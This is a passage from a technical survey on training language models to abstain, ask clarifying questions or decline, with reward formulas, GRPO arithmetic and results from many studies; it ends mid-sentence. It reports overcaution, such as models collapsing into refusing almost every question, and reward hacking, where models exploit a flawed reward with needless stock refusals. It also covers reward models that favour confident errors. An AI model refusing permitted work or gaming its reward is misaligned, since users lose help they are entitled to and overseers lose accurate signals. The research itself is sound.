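A model asked for a stock tip can lack market data, lack details about the user's finances and be bound by a policy against investment advice, all at once. Models differ more over such requests than over plainly dangerous ones. In tests by Li and colleagues, models withheld what the user asked for in 95% of cases involving violent crime, but only 47% of those involving specialized advice.

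A labeller should record all three reasons, because removing one leaves the others in place and changes the right response. If the developer's policy forbids a recommendation, the model should decline to pick a stock, and could explain how people usually compare investments. If the policy allows one but the model has no price data, it should say so at once, since asking about the user's savings first would suggest that a recommendation will follow. If the policy allows one and a market-data tool is connected, the model should ask about the user's finances.

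Requests with unclear intent are harder to label because the missing detail determines whether there is an objection. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), a paper from OpenAI, classifies a user's intent as benign, unclear or malicious. One of its examples of unclear intent is a request for code to get back into the user's own account, when the same code could break into someone else's. The labeller cannot answer the first question with "yes" or "no" here, so the question needs a third option, "it depends", with a note of what it depends on.

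The model might then ask whose account it is. This differs from asking which *Casino Royale* the user means, because the model would give a release date for either film but would refuse after one of the answers about the account. If both examples carry only the label "ask", training could teach the model to question people's motives over harmless requests, or to treat any reply as permission. Separate labels for a missing detail and a missing purpose would let developers check for both problems.

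Asking about purpose is also weak protection, because a thief can claim to own the account. If the possible harm is severe, the user's word may not be enough, and the model should decline whatever the user answers. In milder cases, it can often skip the question and give help that is safe either way, such as the official steps for recovering an account.

The judge prompt in *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) covers requests that have both a harmless and a harmful reading. A response is appropriate if it either helps with the harmless reading or asks a clarifying question without refusing. It is unsafe if any of its content would be harmful under the harmful reading.

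*Useless but Safe?* (2026) covers what happens after a model refuses such a request, comparing users who explain a harmless purpose with users who only push back or rephrase. Only the first group gives the model new information, so a model that then complies with the second group's request has not resolved any uncertainty about intent.

### The argument that the split is artificial

These cases suggest an objection to the whole scheme, namely that safety refusals are themselves a response to uncertainty. Suppose a share q of the people who send a certain request would misuse the answer. Let B be the benefit of an answer to a legitimate user and H the harm from a misused one. Answering does more good than harm on average if

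$$(1-q)B > qH, \qquad \text{or} \qquad q < \frac{B}{B+H}$$

If the harm from one misuse is nine times the benefit from one legitimate use, the model should answer only when fewer than 10% of the people asking would misuse the answer. If the model had reliable information about each user's purpose, it could avoid this trade-off by helping the trainee locksmith and refusing the burglar. On this view, declining the lock-picking request is a response to missing information, much like asking which film the user means.

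When a model says it cannot do something, the reason may also be a choice its developers made. Von Recum and colleagues list the model's lack of a favourite colour under "cannot", but a language model can name a colour. If it declines, its developers probably trained it to. Similarly, a model may lack a tool because its developer withheld it for safety reasons.

The reasons do overlap, and an objection to a request often rests on a guess about the user. But in the lock example the model is unsure what the user will do, in the film example what the user means, and in the novel example whether the book exists. If the model becomes surer of its facts about locks, q stays the same and H may rise, because a more accurate tutorial is more useful to a burglar. A training signal that treats all three as one kind of doubt would therefore respond to the wrong evidence.

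Because the reasons for non-compliance can overlap, a request could have several labels, with an order of precedence to determine the response. An objection to the request would come first, then a limit that no detail from the user could remove, then missing details. If a user asked a text-only model for a graphic image, the model would decline because of the objection, and the lack of an image tool would be recorded as a second label.

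However, if objections come first and labellers mark one whenever they are in doubt, every borderline request becomes a refusal. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of biological research requests, uses three language models as judges and adopts the most restrictive label when all three disagree. This rule somewhat raises the refusal rate measured in a benchmark, but if applied to training labels it would teach a model to refuse in the cases where labellers were least sure that it should. *RefusalBench* also flags items for human review when its judges agree poorly, and human review is the safer way to handle disputed objections in training data.

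## Setting rewards for asking, abstaining and declining

Labels let a developer score a response by the reason for holding back, instead of giving every refusal the same reward. For example, the developer can reward "I have no record of that novel" after the question about *Starlight Reverie* but withhold the reward after the question about *Pride and Prejudice*.

Most recent work on such rewards uses group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. The model writes several responses to the same request, often eight, and the training program scores each one. It then converts the scores into advantages:

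$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here r_i is the reward for response i and G is the number of responses in the group. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. Responses in a group all answer the same request, so a high reward for abstaining on one request does not raise the score of a refusal on another. Updates can still spread through shared parameters, so separate rewards remove only one of the two causes of spillover.

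### Three scores for a factual question

A two-valued reward scores abstentions and wrong answers the same, so a model loses nothing by guessing. *TruthRL* instead gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B with this reward and tested it on CRAG, a set of factual questions, with retrieved documents in the prompt. Wrong answers fell from 43.5% to 19.4%, and correct answers rose from 48.8% to 56.6%.

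With the two-valued reward, the model answered more questions correctly on the same test (60.3%), but it got 39.5% wrong because it almost never abstained. Across four benchmarks without documents, the three-valued reward cut wrong answers from 53% to 21% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point.

The table shows the advantages that the three-valued reward gives in some possible groups of eight attempts.

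| Attempts in the group | Correct | Abstaining | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 wrong, 2 abstaining | – | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 1 correct, 5 wrong, 2 abstaining | +2.12 | +0.71 | −0.71 |
| 4 correct, 2 wrong, 2 abstaining | +0.90 | −0.30 | −1.51 |
| 8 abstaining | – | 0 | – |

If six attempts are wrong (−1 each) and two abstain (0 each), the average reward is −0.75. An abstention is 0.75 above that average and a wrong answer is 0.25 below it. Dividing by the standard deviation, 0.43, gives advantages of 1.73 and −0.58. Lowering the reward for abstaining to −0.9 would give exactly the same advantages, because the standard deviation shrinks in proportion to the gap between the two rewards. In a group of only wrong and abstaining attempts, abstention therefore gets a positive advantage whenever its reward is even slightly higher than that of a wrong answer.

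By this arithmetic, abstaining is penalized only when correct attempts outnumber wrong ones. With one correct attempt and five wrong ones, abstaining still gains. Wei and colleagues, however, say that abstaining is penalized in every group that also has a correct attempt. They did find that abstention became rarer in groups with a correct attempt as training went on, perhaps because the correct answer can gain much more than the abstention does.

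### How abstention takes over

Early in training, a model may get many questions wrong on every attempt. In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) found that groups with only wrong and abstaining attempts dominated the mixed groups that influence abstention. Each such group makes abstaining more probable, and the change can carry over to questions the model could have answered. Once the model abstains on all eight attempts at a question, every advantage is zero and it stops learning from that question. In their runs with the smallest batches, the three-valued reward quickly led the model to abstain on every question, which they call the "abstention trap".

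Even a tiny reward for abstaining can make a model abstain on almost every question. In *To Answer or to Abstain* (Zhang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had to search Wikipedia several times before answering. A correct answer earned 1 and a wrong answer 0. When abstaining earned 0.05, the model abstained on 99.9% of the questions and answered none correctly, compared with 49% answered correctly when abstaining earned nothing.

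The same model did not collapse if it had first learned from 5,000 examples of successful searches. It then refused 24% of questions with a reward of 0.2, and only 44% even with a reward of 0.8. The model already answered many questions correctly, so more of its groups contained an attempt that scored higher than abstaining.

*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the reward for abstaining for two models on multiple-choice medical questions. Correct answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1.

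| Reward for abstaining | Granite 2B abstained | Qwen 4B abstained |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0% | 0% |
| −0.25 | 7% | 6.5% |
| 0 | 78% | 16% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 41% |

Before training, Granite answered 46.8% of the questions correctly, which would earn −0.06 on average. Qwen answered 67.5% correctly, which would earn 0.35. Granite's abstentions jumped when the reward for abstaining rose past its average for answering. For Qwen, even an abstention reward of 0.3 was below that average. Granite should have kept answering the questions it usually got right, but it seems to have learned one policy for the whole test. The test had only about 100 questions, so small differences in the table mean little.

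Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, give a mathematical account of this kind of collapse. It needs three conditions: answering everything loses points on average, abstaining is one of the model's actions, and the decision to abstain depends on something shared across questions. Suppose the model answers with probability σ(v), where v is a number that training adjusts. The pressure on v is then

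$$\sigma'(v)\,\big[\,m(q) - \beta (v - v_0)\,\big], \qquad \sigma'(v) = \sigma(v)\,(1 - \sigma(v))$$

Here q is the chance that the model's answer is correct, and m(q) is the expected reward for answering. The second term comes from the usual penalty for drifting away from the starting model, where v was v₀, and β sets the penalty's strength. This penalty may not prevent a collapse, because σ′(v) multiplies both terms. As σ′(v) falls from 0.25 when the model answers half the time to about 0.01 when it answers 1% of the time, it weakens both the incentive to answer good questions and the pull back to the starting model.

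The average reward rises towards zero during the collapse, so a developer who watches only the reward would see steady improvement. In a test with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the penalty on wrong answers made the model stop answering questions it could still solve within ten training steps. A single run with a 7-billion-parameter model later recovered, as the theory allows. The proof covers a simplified model of the decision to answer, and Che and colleagues say that an ordinary Transformer, the design behind most language models, does not meet the conditions of their more general result.

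They also show that GRPO can cancel the effect of a harsher penalty. If a wrong answer loses 4.5 points, answering has a higher expected reward than abstaining only when the model is more than 82% likely to be right. But in a group with seven abstentions and one answer, the answer's advantage is √7, or about 2.65, if it is correct and −2.65 if it is wrong, whether the penalty is 1 point or 4.5. Training on such groups therefore encourages the model to answer when it is more than 50% likely to be right, rather than 82%.

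### Rewards that depend on what the model knows

Most of the proposed fixes make the reward for abstaining depend on the question. If at least one attempt in the group is correct, Gao and colleagues treat the question as within the model's knowledge and score an abstention −1, the same as a wrong answer. If no attempt is correct, an abstention scores 1 and a wrong answer still scores −1.

This changes the abstentions' advantage in the second group of the table above from +0.71 to −0.38. The first group stays the same because GRPO's rescaling cancels the larger reward for abstaining. Gao and colleagues therefore added an earlier training stage, in which the reward on half the questions is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. On those questions, a group without a correct attempt provides no training signal, so the model can get better at answering before the pressure to abstain becomes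 dominant. Their results for Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, were as follows.

| Training | Correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 6.0% | 55.3% |
| Two-valued reward | 56.3% | 0.0% | 43.7% |
| Three-valued reward | 34.9% | 53.6% | 11.5% |
| New reward, without the earlier stage | 36.0% | 50.0% | 14.0% |
| New reward, with the earlier stage | 42.7% | 40.6% | 16.7% |

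Most of the recovered accuracy came from the earlier stage. But when that stage used the two-valued reward for all the questions, the model stopped abstaining altogether and never started again, because the later stage had no abstentions to reward.

In the experiment, abstention also spread to other tasks. The models trained only on search queries, but after training with the three-valued reward, Llama abstained on 28% of the reasoning tasks in BIG-Bench Hard, up from 2%, and its accuracy fell from 64% to 53%. With the new method, it abstained on 11% and its accuracy was 62.5%.

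However, a lucky guess can count as knowledge under this rule. Suppose an answer key lists only 2006 for *Casino Royale*, and the model picks one of the two films at random. If it guesses eight times, at least one guess will be correct more than 99% of the time. The rule would then class the question as answerable and penalize the model for abstaining. It would also penalize the model for asking which film the user means if the scorer counts that as abstention. A reward based on the model's knowledge therefore still needs a separate label for ambiguity.

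Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the chance p of a correct answer to each question before this training begins. Their base reward for abstaining is 1 − p^γ, where γ is a "courage" factor between 0 and 1 that the developer chooses. The reward for answering is p on average. With γ = 1, abstaining has the higher average reward when p is below 50%, and with γ = 0.2 only when p is below about 25%. They also lower the reward when the model refuses more often than expected and raise it when the model refuses less often.

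With γ = 0.2, the model that had first learned to search refused 19% of questions. Its accuracy across all questions fell from 55% to 53%, but its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 56% to 66%. The model that had not first learned to search no longer collapsed and refused 25% of questions. Zhang and colleagues warn that such a reward could teach a model to refuse more often on topics it knows less well, including minority cultures and low-resource languages.

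Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, keep the three rewards unchanged and adjust the advantage of abstaining afterwards. They add 1 − 2p̂ to it, where p̂ is the share of correct answers among the attempts that gave an answer. With one correct attempt and five wrong ones, this adds 0.67. Adding the same amount to the reward instead would shift the group's average and standard deviation, and the advantage of the correct answer, which the model most needs to learn from, would fall from 2.12 to 1.54. In their test, changing the reward directly lowered accuracy by 0.76 points.

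*TIAR* beat the ordinary three-valued reward on abstention in only 17 of the 31 datasets in *AbstentionBench*, and its accuracy was almost the same. Each result comes from one short training run, so the evidence for an improvement is weak. The method also rewards abstention more strongly when every attempt fails, which could make the trap worse for a model that answers few questions correctly at the start of training.

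Che and colleagues remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports its confidence c, and it receives a reward of 1 − (Y − c)², where Y is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not. A model with a 60% chance of being right receives 0.76 on average if it reports 60%, and 0.60 if it reports certainty. The developer then chooses a confidence threshold and withholds answers that fall below it. In their experiments, this raised accuracy, calibration and the number of questions answered.

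This approach helps keep the kinds of non-compliance apart. The model never practises a refusal sentence for questions it cannot answer, so no such sentence can spread to other kinds of question. But a confidence report covers only whether an answer is correct. A developer could not use it to detect that a question has two readings or that a correct answer would be dangerous.

At first, Granite almost never answered open-ended maths problems with "I don't know", so reinforcement learning had too few abstentions to reward. Jha and colleagues had to add fine-tuning on examples of abstention.

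### Paying for a useful clarification

A user learns little from "I don't know" if the problem lies in the question. For example, one question in *Abstain-R1* asks for x² + y but never defines y. On unanswerable questions like this, the paper gives a model 0.3 for abstaining, another 0.7 for correctly naming what is missing, and nothing for attempting an answer. A small verifier model checks the explanation against a reference. On answerable questions, a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. A response can also earn a separate point for its format.

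Suppose the model believes that a question is unanswerable with probability u, and that it would certainly solve the question otherwise. Leaving out the point for format, the expected rewards are

$$\text{answer: } 1-u \qquad \text{abstain and name the gap: } 2u-1 \qquad \text{abstain only: } 1.3u-1$$

Abstaining is then better than answering when u is above 67% if the model can explain what is wrong with the question, and above 87% if it can't. A model that can't explain the problem therefore needs to be more certain before it abstains.

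The same reward discourages the model from admitting ignorance when a question has an answer that it does not know. A guess scores at least 0, but "I don't know" scores −1. *TruthRL* instead scores "I don't know" above a wrong guess. *Abstain-R1* separates faulty questions from gaps in the model's knowledge, but it teaches the model to guess when it does not know the answer.

The model, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, was trained first on 4,600 worked examples and then with the reward. The table compares it with variants that lack one part of the training.

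| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: "I don't know" | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: named the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Examples only | 55.4% | 17.3% | 51.9% | 37.0% |
| Reward only, no examples | 53.3% | 12.5% | 65.1% | 8.5% |
| No reward for naming the gap | 55.9% | 17.2% | 64.5% | 50.2% |
| No penalty for needless abstention | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
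| Full training | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |

The full model identified the gap more often than DeepSeek-R1, a far larger reasoning model from 2025, which did so on 46.5% of these questions. DeepSeek-R1 did much better on the answerable questions, getting 78.6% correct.

The extra 0.7 accounts for only about five points of the improvement in naming the gap. The examples mattered more, since without them the model learned to abstain but rarely explained why. Jha and colleagues had the same difficulty with abstention in maths. Learning to abstain also made the model less accurate on answerable questions. The comparison with the untrained model doesn't show this, but accuracy on those questions rose to 67.5% when the unanswerable ones were removed from reinforcement learning.

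*Abstain-R1* excludes questions whose meaning is unclear, such as the one about *Casino Royale*, and rewards a clarification only after an "I don't know". A reward for asking needs to account for the chance that the user replies and then gets a better answer.

### When a question is worth the interruption

The value of asking is the expected gain from knowing the missing detail, less the cost of interrupting the user. Let z be the detail, U(a, z) the value of response a when the detail is z, and c the cost of the interruption. Asking is worthwhile if

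$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_a U(a,z)\Big] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_z\big[U(a,z)\big] > c$$

The first term is the average value of the best response once the model knows the detail, and the second is the value of the best response it can give without knowing it.

Suppose the right date for *Casino Royale* is worth 1 and the wrong one −1. If users are equally likely to mean either film, a guess is worth 0 on average, and asking is better if the interruption subtracts less than 1. If nine users in ten mean the 2006 film, guessing that one is worth 0.8, so asking is better only if the interruption subtracts less than 0.2. Giving both dates may be better still. If the extra reading subtracts 0.1, that reply is worth 0.9 without any interruption. A model cannot cover the possibilities this way when a user forgot to paste in their code, so a question is worth much more in that case.

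For the question about *Starlight Reverie*, no detail from the user would change the best response, so the two terms are equal and asking only adds a penalty. The same is true of the lock-picking request if U includes harm to other people and the model should decline whatever the kind of lock.

This value is hard to reward directly because the gain comes only after the user replies, so a score for the first response alone cannot measure it. A developer could have a simulated user reply during training, score the final answer and deduct c for each question. The fixed 0.7 in *Abstain-R1* is a simpler substitute, but it would be the same whether a detail changes everything or hardly matters.

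### Scoring the output instead of the refusal

Refusal training for safety rewards a model for refusing the right requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* describes a failure of this training in which OpenAI's o3 model received two prompts for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the prompt that read like an engineering problem and refused the one that sounded more suspicious.

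OpenAI's alternative, which it used for GPT-5 in 2025, scores the response itself:

$$r = h \cdot s$$

The safety score s runs from 0 for a serious violation of the content policy to 1 for full compliance. The helpfulness score h also runs from 0 to 1. A response can be helpful directly, by doing what the user asked, or indirectly, by giving a clear reason for declining and offering a useful alternative.

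A full lock-picking tutorial might have h = 1 and s = 0, for a reward of 0. A bare "I can't help with that" might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1. Declining openly and explaining how to find a locksmith might earn 0.6. The reward includes no bonus for refusing, so training favors a more helpful safe response over a short refusal.

Because the scores multiply, a response with a small violation can still get a higher reward than a compliant one. For example, a response with h = 0.9 and s = 0.7 would get 0.63, slightly more than the suggestion to call a locksmith. How well the reward discourages borderline answers therefore depends on how steeply s falls as violations become more serious.

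Before reinforcement learning, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: full answers to harmless requests, general guidance when a detailed answer would be risky, and refusals with a reason and an alternative when it cannot safely help even in part. OpenAI also changed the criterion in its policy on wrongdoing to whether a response would make harm materially easier. The policy allows a broad overview of how car thieves work, but if a user announces a plan to cause harm, the model should refuse to answer even general questions.

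OpenAI compared two models that differed only in their safety training, using about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT. The new method made responses safer on prompts with both legitimate and harmful uses, and about equally safe on plainly harmless or malicious ones. It also made safe responses more helpful, but that last comparison counts only responses a grader judged safe, so it may cover different prompts for each model.

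Later work continues to explore safer alternatives, but some of it keeps refusal. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of training research on explanations and safer alternatives, along with a method that steers a model's activations towards safe content while the model runs. Its own aim is to make refusals more constructive while preserving the boundary between answering and refusing. Preserving that boundary keeps safety refusals recognisable, which helps distinguish them from other kinds of non-compliance.

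### Separate rewards for reasoning and answer

A reasoning model can also get different rewards for different parts of one response. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* observes that models rarely consider a harmful reading of a request and then recover. They tend to either avoid that reading from the start or follow it into a harmful answer.

In the paper, Kim and Kumar trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, SEAR, to do both steps. On harmful prompts, the reward rises with how harmful the model's reasoning is, up to a limit, and with how safe its final answer is. On harmless prompts, the reward depends on how helpful the whole response is. The idea is that working through the harmful reading helps the model judge whether a request calls for a refusal.

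Adding the two rewards together for the whole response soon made the answers safe, but the reasoning kept growing more harmful, even on harmless prompts, where the model also became less helpful. Skipping responses whose answers were already safe reduced harmful reasoning instead. The method worked once each reward applied only to the tokens it concerned, with separate advantages for the reasoning and the answer.

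SEAR scored 0.930 on a measure that combines resistance to attacks with answering harmless prompts that sound dangerous. A model trained with only the reward for safe answers scored 0.892, and one trained with the combined reward for the whole response scored 0.910. The measure is a quadratic mean, which favours uneven results, so scores of 1.0 and 0.8 come out slightly ahead of two scores of 0.9. The researchers averaged the weights of four training runs for each method, so the figures do not show how much individual runs varied.

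The safety reward depends only on whether the answer contains harmful content. A refusal, a question about the user's purpose and an honest "I don't know" could all score close to 1 after a harmful prompt. This avoids rewarding refusals specifically, but it doesn't train the model to choose the response that fits the prompt.

### Reward models that mark down doubt

Even a carefully planned reward can fail if a reward model penalises expressions of uncertainty. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on questions about general knowledge, reasoning and maths. They put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" in front of some answers and measured how often each reward model ranked the correct answer first. Accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer was hedged.

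A reward model that can judge the answers should rank a plain correct answer first, then a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a plain wrong answer last. All five reward models ranked the plain wrong answer above the hedged wrong answer significantly more often than not. Training a language model on those scores would teach it to state its errors confidently.

Three of the five reward models belong to the Skywork family, which also supplied part of SEAR's helpfulness score. A reward designed to reduce needless refusals could therefore also discourage honest expressions of doubt. Fein and colleagues tested hedged answers, not outright abstentions, so a reward model might score an abstention such as "I have no record of that novel" differently.

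They reduced the bias without retraining. For each reward model, they used hedged and plain versions of the same answers to compute a direction for hedging, then removed that direction from the activations before the model produced a score.

After the change, the reward models preferred plain answers on the questions they had ranked correctly and hedged answers on those they had got wrong. The correction did not noticeably reduce accuracy on a general benchmark for reward models. The method suits a bias that lies roughly along a single direction, and it worked poorly on flattery.

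### A reward that favoured refusing

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, deliberately trained models with a flawed reward. The models had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. Apart from small adjustments for length and repetition, the first reward depended only on the type of case and whether the response contained a typical refusal phrase.

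| Case | Refuse: first reward | Answer: first reward | Refuse: corrected | Answer: corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | +3.0 | −3.0 | +2.0 | −2.5 |
| Harmless | −1.5 | +1.5 | −1.5 | +1.0 |
| Ambiguous | +2.0 | +0.5 | −0.2 | +0.5 |

In an ambiguous case, refusing earned 1.5 points more than answering, whatever the image showed. The models learned to refuse too much, often with short stock refusals. With ambiguous cases included, a judge found that 48.1% of responses from the smallest model (2 billion parameters) exploited the reward instead of doing the task. These included needless refusals and generic answers that ignored the question.

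The corrected reward favored answering in ambiguous cases. It also halved the weight of the scores in the table and added up to 3 points for using words from a reference answer. The share of responses that exploited the reward fell from 48.1% to 30.6%. For the largest model, with 32 billion parameters, it fell from 18.3% to 11.9% in runs without ambiguous cases. Even then, the judge rated 26% of that model's responses worse than those it gave before reinforcement learning, down from 55% under the first reward.

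The 2.0 for refusing ambiguous cases explains only part of the problem. Without any ambiguous cases in training or testing, the smallest model still exploited the first reward in 42.6% of its responses. The scores for the other two cases already favoured caution. If a model thinks an image is risky with probability u, refusing earns more than answering when

$$3u - 1.5(1-u) > -3u + 1.5(1-u), \qquad \text{or} \qquad u > \tfrac{1}{3}$$

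The corrected scores move this threshold only to about 36%. The points for matching the reference answer probably had a larger effect. An answer that contains a quarter of the reference's words earns 1.5 points for the match, whereas the corrected scores, after halving, favor answering by only 0.35 in an ambiguous case. Yao and colleagues changed the scores and added the word match at the same time, so their results don't show how much each change contributed.

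Neither reward had a category for uncertainty. The list of refusal phrases includes "unable to", so "I'm unable to read the label in this blurred photo" counts as a refusal. If the image is harmless, the first reward's scores in the table would give that honest reply −1.5 and a confident guess at the label +1.5.

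## Contrast examples, reason tokens and training order

After labelling the reasons, a developer still has to choose which answerable requests to include, whether to show the model the labels, and which behaviour to teach first. Researchers have tested each of these choices, but mostly one at a time.

### A contrast example for each reason

A good contrast example removes the reason for holding back and changes little else. The edit therefore depends on the reason.

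| Reason | Request | Contrast example | Check before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing detail | When did *Casino Royale* come out? | When did the 2006 film *Casino Royale* come out? | Only one answer fits |
| Unknown fact | Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*? | Who wrote the novel *Jane Eyre*? | The model gets it right repeatedly |
| Missing tool | Summarise the article at this link | The same request with the article pasted in | The text is complete |
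| Objection | Write a tutorial on picking a front-door lock | Write a tutorial on oiling a front-door lock | The answer is safe for anyone to have |

A developer can reuse most of these examples for another model, but has to retest the question about *Jane Eyre*, because a smaller model may not know the answer.

For the matched prompts in *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son and colleagues set a minimum for how much wording a control must share with the original. They required the same opening, the same main keywords and a Jaccard similarity of at least 0.5. This is the number of different words that two prompts A and B have in common, divided by the number of different words in the two together:

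$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The tutorials on picking and oiling a lock share six of eight words, or 0.75. The meal-plan tutorial that Itai and colleagues paired with the lock-picking request shares only four of 11, or 0.36. A model trained on the lock-picking and meal-plan pair could learn to refuse everything about locks and still respond correctly to both prompts. But the rule is strict for short questions. With *Jane Eyre*, the score just reaches 0.5, while with *Pride and Prejudice*, which is one word longer, it is 0.44 and would fail.

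Son and colleagues also revised prompts that contained words such as "fictional" or "illegally". In training data, such words would let a model pick the right response without considering the rest of the request. A developer could use similar sets of prompts to teach a model when to admit ignorance and when to decline, though Son and colleagues used theirs only to analyse models.

### What contrast examples changed

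When Jain and colleagues trained on CoCoNot, adding one contrast example for every ten refusals cut over-refusal from 31.8% to 18.2%. This is a large effect for so few examples, but the model still refused almost one in five requests it should have answered. In their experiment with time-sensitive questions, they used one contrast example per refusal, and refusals stopped spreading.

Safety contrast examples are hard to write by hand because current models already answer the obvious ones. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *FalseReject*, automated the work with several language models. One model extracts the people, places and objects from a toxic prompt. A generator uses them to write a harmless prompt that sounds dangerous, then revises it based on feedback from a discriminator that checks whether it is really unsafe. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one model in a test pool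 refused it and a final check found it harmless. This produced about 15,000 training prompts in 44 categories.

Each training response points out that the request has a safe and an unsafe reading, answers the safe one in detail and explains the concern about the unsafe one. It may also encourage the user to clarify their intent.

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples, with and without 1,300 of the new ones. The general examples came from either Tulu 3, a broad instruction dataset, or OpenThoughts, a dataset of worked reasoning. The table gives the share of acceptable responses from Llama 3 8B. Careful partial answers always count as acceptable, as do full answers to harmless prompts and refusals of harmful ones.

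| Training data | Harmless, FalseReject test | Harmless, OR-Bench | Harmful, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | 57% | 45% | 100% |
| Tulu 3 and FalseReject | 99% | 65% | 100% |
| OpenThoughts | 97% | 98% | 17% |
| OpenThoughts and FalseReject | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With Tulu 3, the gain on OR-Bench was 20 points, half the gain on the team's own test, whose prompts come from the same process as the training data. The OR-Bench gain is probably a better guide to the effect on unfamiliar requests.

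The OpenThoughts rows are more surprising because adding answers to harmless prompts raised safe responses to harmful ones from 17% to 100%, although the added data contained no direct refusals. The model seems to have learned from those answers to look for dangerous readings of a prompt, so the wording of answers in contrast examples matters too. If many of those answers ask about the user's intent, the model might start asking about it when there is no reason for concern, and these tests would not detect that.

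Lu and colleagues cite a 2023 finding that a training mix with about 5% refusals is often enough to get safe responses to roughly 95% of toxic prompts. At CoCoNot's ratio of one contrast example for every ten refusals, contrast examples would make up 0.5% of that mix. *FalseReject* used 10%, so developers can include far more contrast examples than CoCoNot's ratio would give.

### A token for each reason

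Jain and colleagues begin each refusal in the training data with a refusal token, using either one token for all refusals or one for each of the five CoCoNot categories. Responses that answer the request begin with a separate token.

The model learns to predict the opening token t from the request x, and then the response y from both:

$$-\log P(t \mid x) \;-\; \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x, t, y_{<i})$$

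The first term trains the model to classify the request, and the second trains it to write a response that suits the category. Because the model classifies the request before it writes the response, a developer can override the classification. By default, the model uses the most probable token, but the developer can instead insert a refusal token whenever its probability exceeds a chosen threshold, without retraining the model.

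Suppose a model gives these probabilities for two requests:

| Request | Answer | Missing tool | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the article at this link | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| How do I kill a Python process? | 0.60 | 0.04 | 0.36 |

The model would answer both requests by default, and would have to make up the summary. If it had learned a single refusal token instead, that token might have a probability of 0.40 for each. Any threshold low enough to stop the invented summary would also make the model refuse the programming question. With separate tokens, a threshold of 0.3 on the token for missing tools stops only the summary.

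Separate thresholds also let a developer weigh the costs of each reason. If p is the probability that a reason applies, M the cost of overlooking it and N the cost of holding back needlessly, the model should hold back when

$$pM > (1-p)N, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p > \frac{N}{M+N}$$

If a wrong guess about *Casino Royale* is four times as bad as a needless question, the model should ask when p is above 20%. If a made-up summary is only one and a half times as bad as a needless "I can't open links", the threshold for missing tools should be 40%. With a single token, both cases have to share one threshold. The rule assumes the token probabilities are accurate, so a developer would have to check them on labelled requests.

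When Jain and colleagues lowered the thresholds for two category tokens, over-refusal stayed near 12%. When they lowered the threshold for the single refusal token, it rose from 13.3% to 22.8%. The comparison favours category tokens, but the single token covers all five categories, so we should expect a smaller rise from changing only two. A fairer test would adjust both models until they gained the same number of correct refusals, and then compare their over-refusal.

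Without adjusted thresholds, the category tokens were no better than a single one. Their F1 score was 0.935, against 0.940 for the single token. F1 combines precision, the share of a model's refusals that were right, with recall, the share of necessary refusals it gave:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Using a refusal token raised F1 even at the default setting. Splitting that token by reason gave the developer more control but did not improve the model's default behaviour. F1 for refusals also doesn't measure whether the model chose the right reason, and giving the right reason is the main benefit of category tokens for a user who needs to know what to do next.

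The humanizing category, which includes many requests for stock tips, was hard to control. There are several reasons to withhold a stock tip, and a threshold for the category's token cannot isolate one of them. A developer would probably have to relabel those requests before a token could help.

Kim and Kim found that refusal spread more easily when every safety response opened with the same words. A single refusal token carries the same risk because it gives every refusal an identical opening. Using a separate token for each reason at least gives unclear questions and dangerous requests different openings. But if the same apology follows every token, the second term of the loss still trains the model to apologise whatever the reason.

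*From Refusal Tokens to Refusal Control* (2026) reports that training a Llama 3 8B model with category tokens produces separable directions for the categories in its activations, and that steering along them improves both safety and reliability. This is some evidence that separate labels lead to separate mechanisms. But Joad and colleagues found clusters of categories in models that had no such tokens, so part of the separation may have existed before the training.

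### Choosing which questions get "I don't know"

In *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*, Zhu, Ma and colleagues identify two problems with using "I don't know" as the target response for every question a model gets wrong. The first, described earlier, is that similar questions can get opposite labels. The second is that the model can learn to answer a question during training while the question's label still calls for "I don't know".

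Their method, CRaFT, selects examples to avoid both problems. For open questions, the researchers sample ten answers. They record the share that are correct, μ, and how similar the answers are to one another, σ, which serves as a measure of certainty. They then fine-tune a copy of the model on about 1,000 questions that it already answers correctly and confidently. This rehearsal adds no new facts. Asking all the questions again gives the change in correctness, Δμ. The candidates for the two kinds of example are

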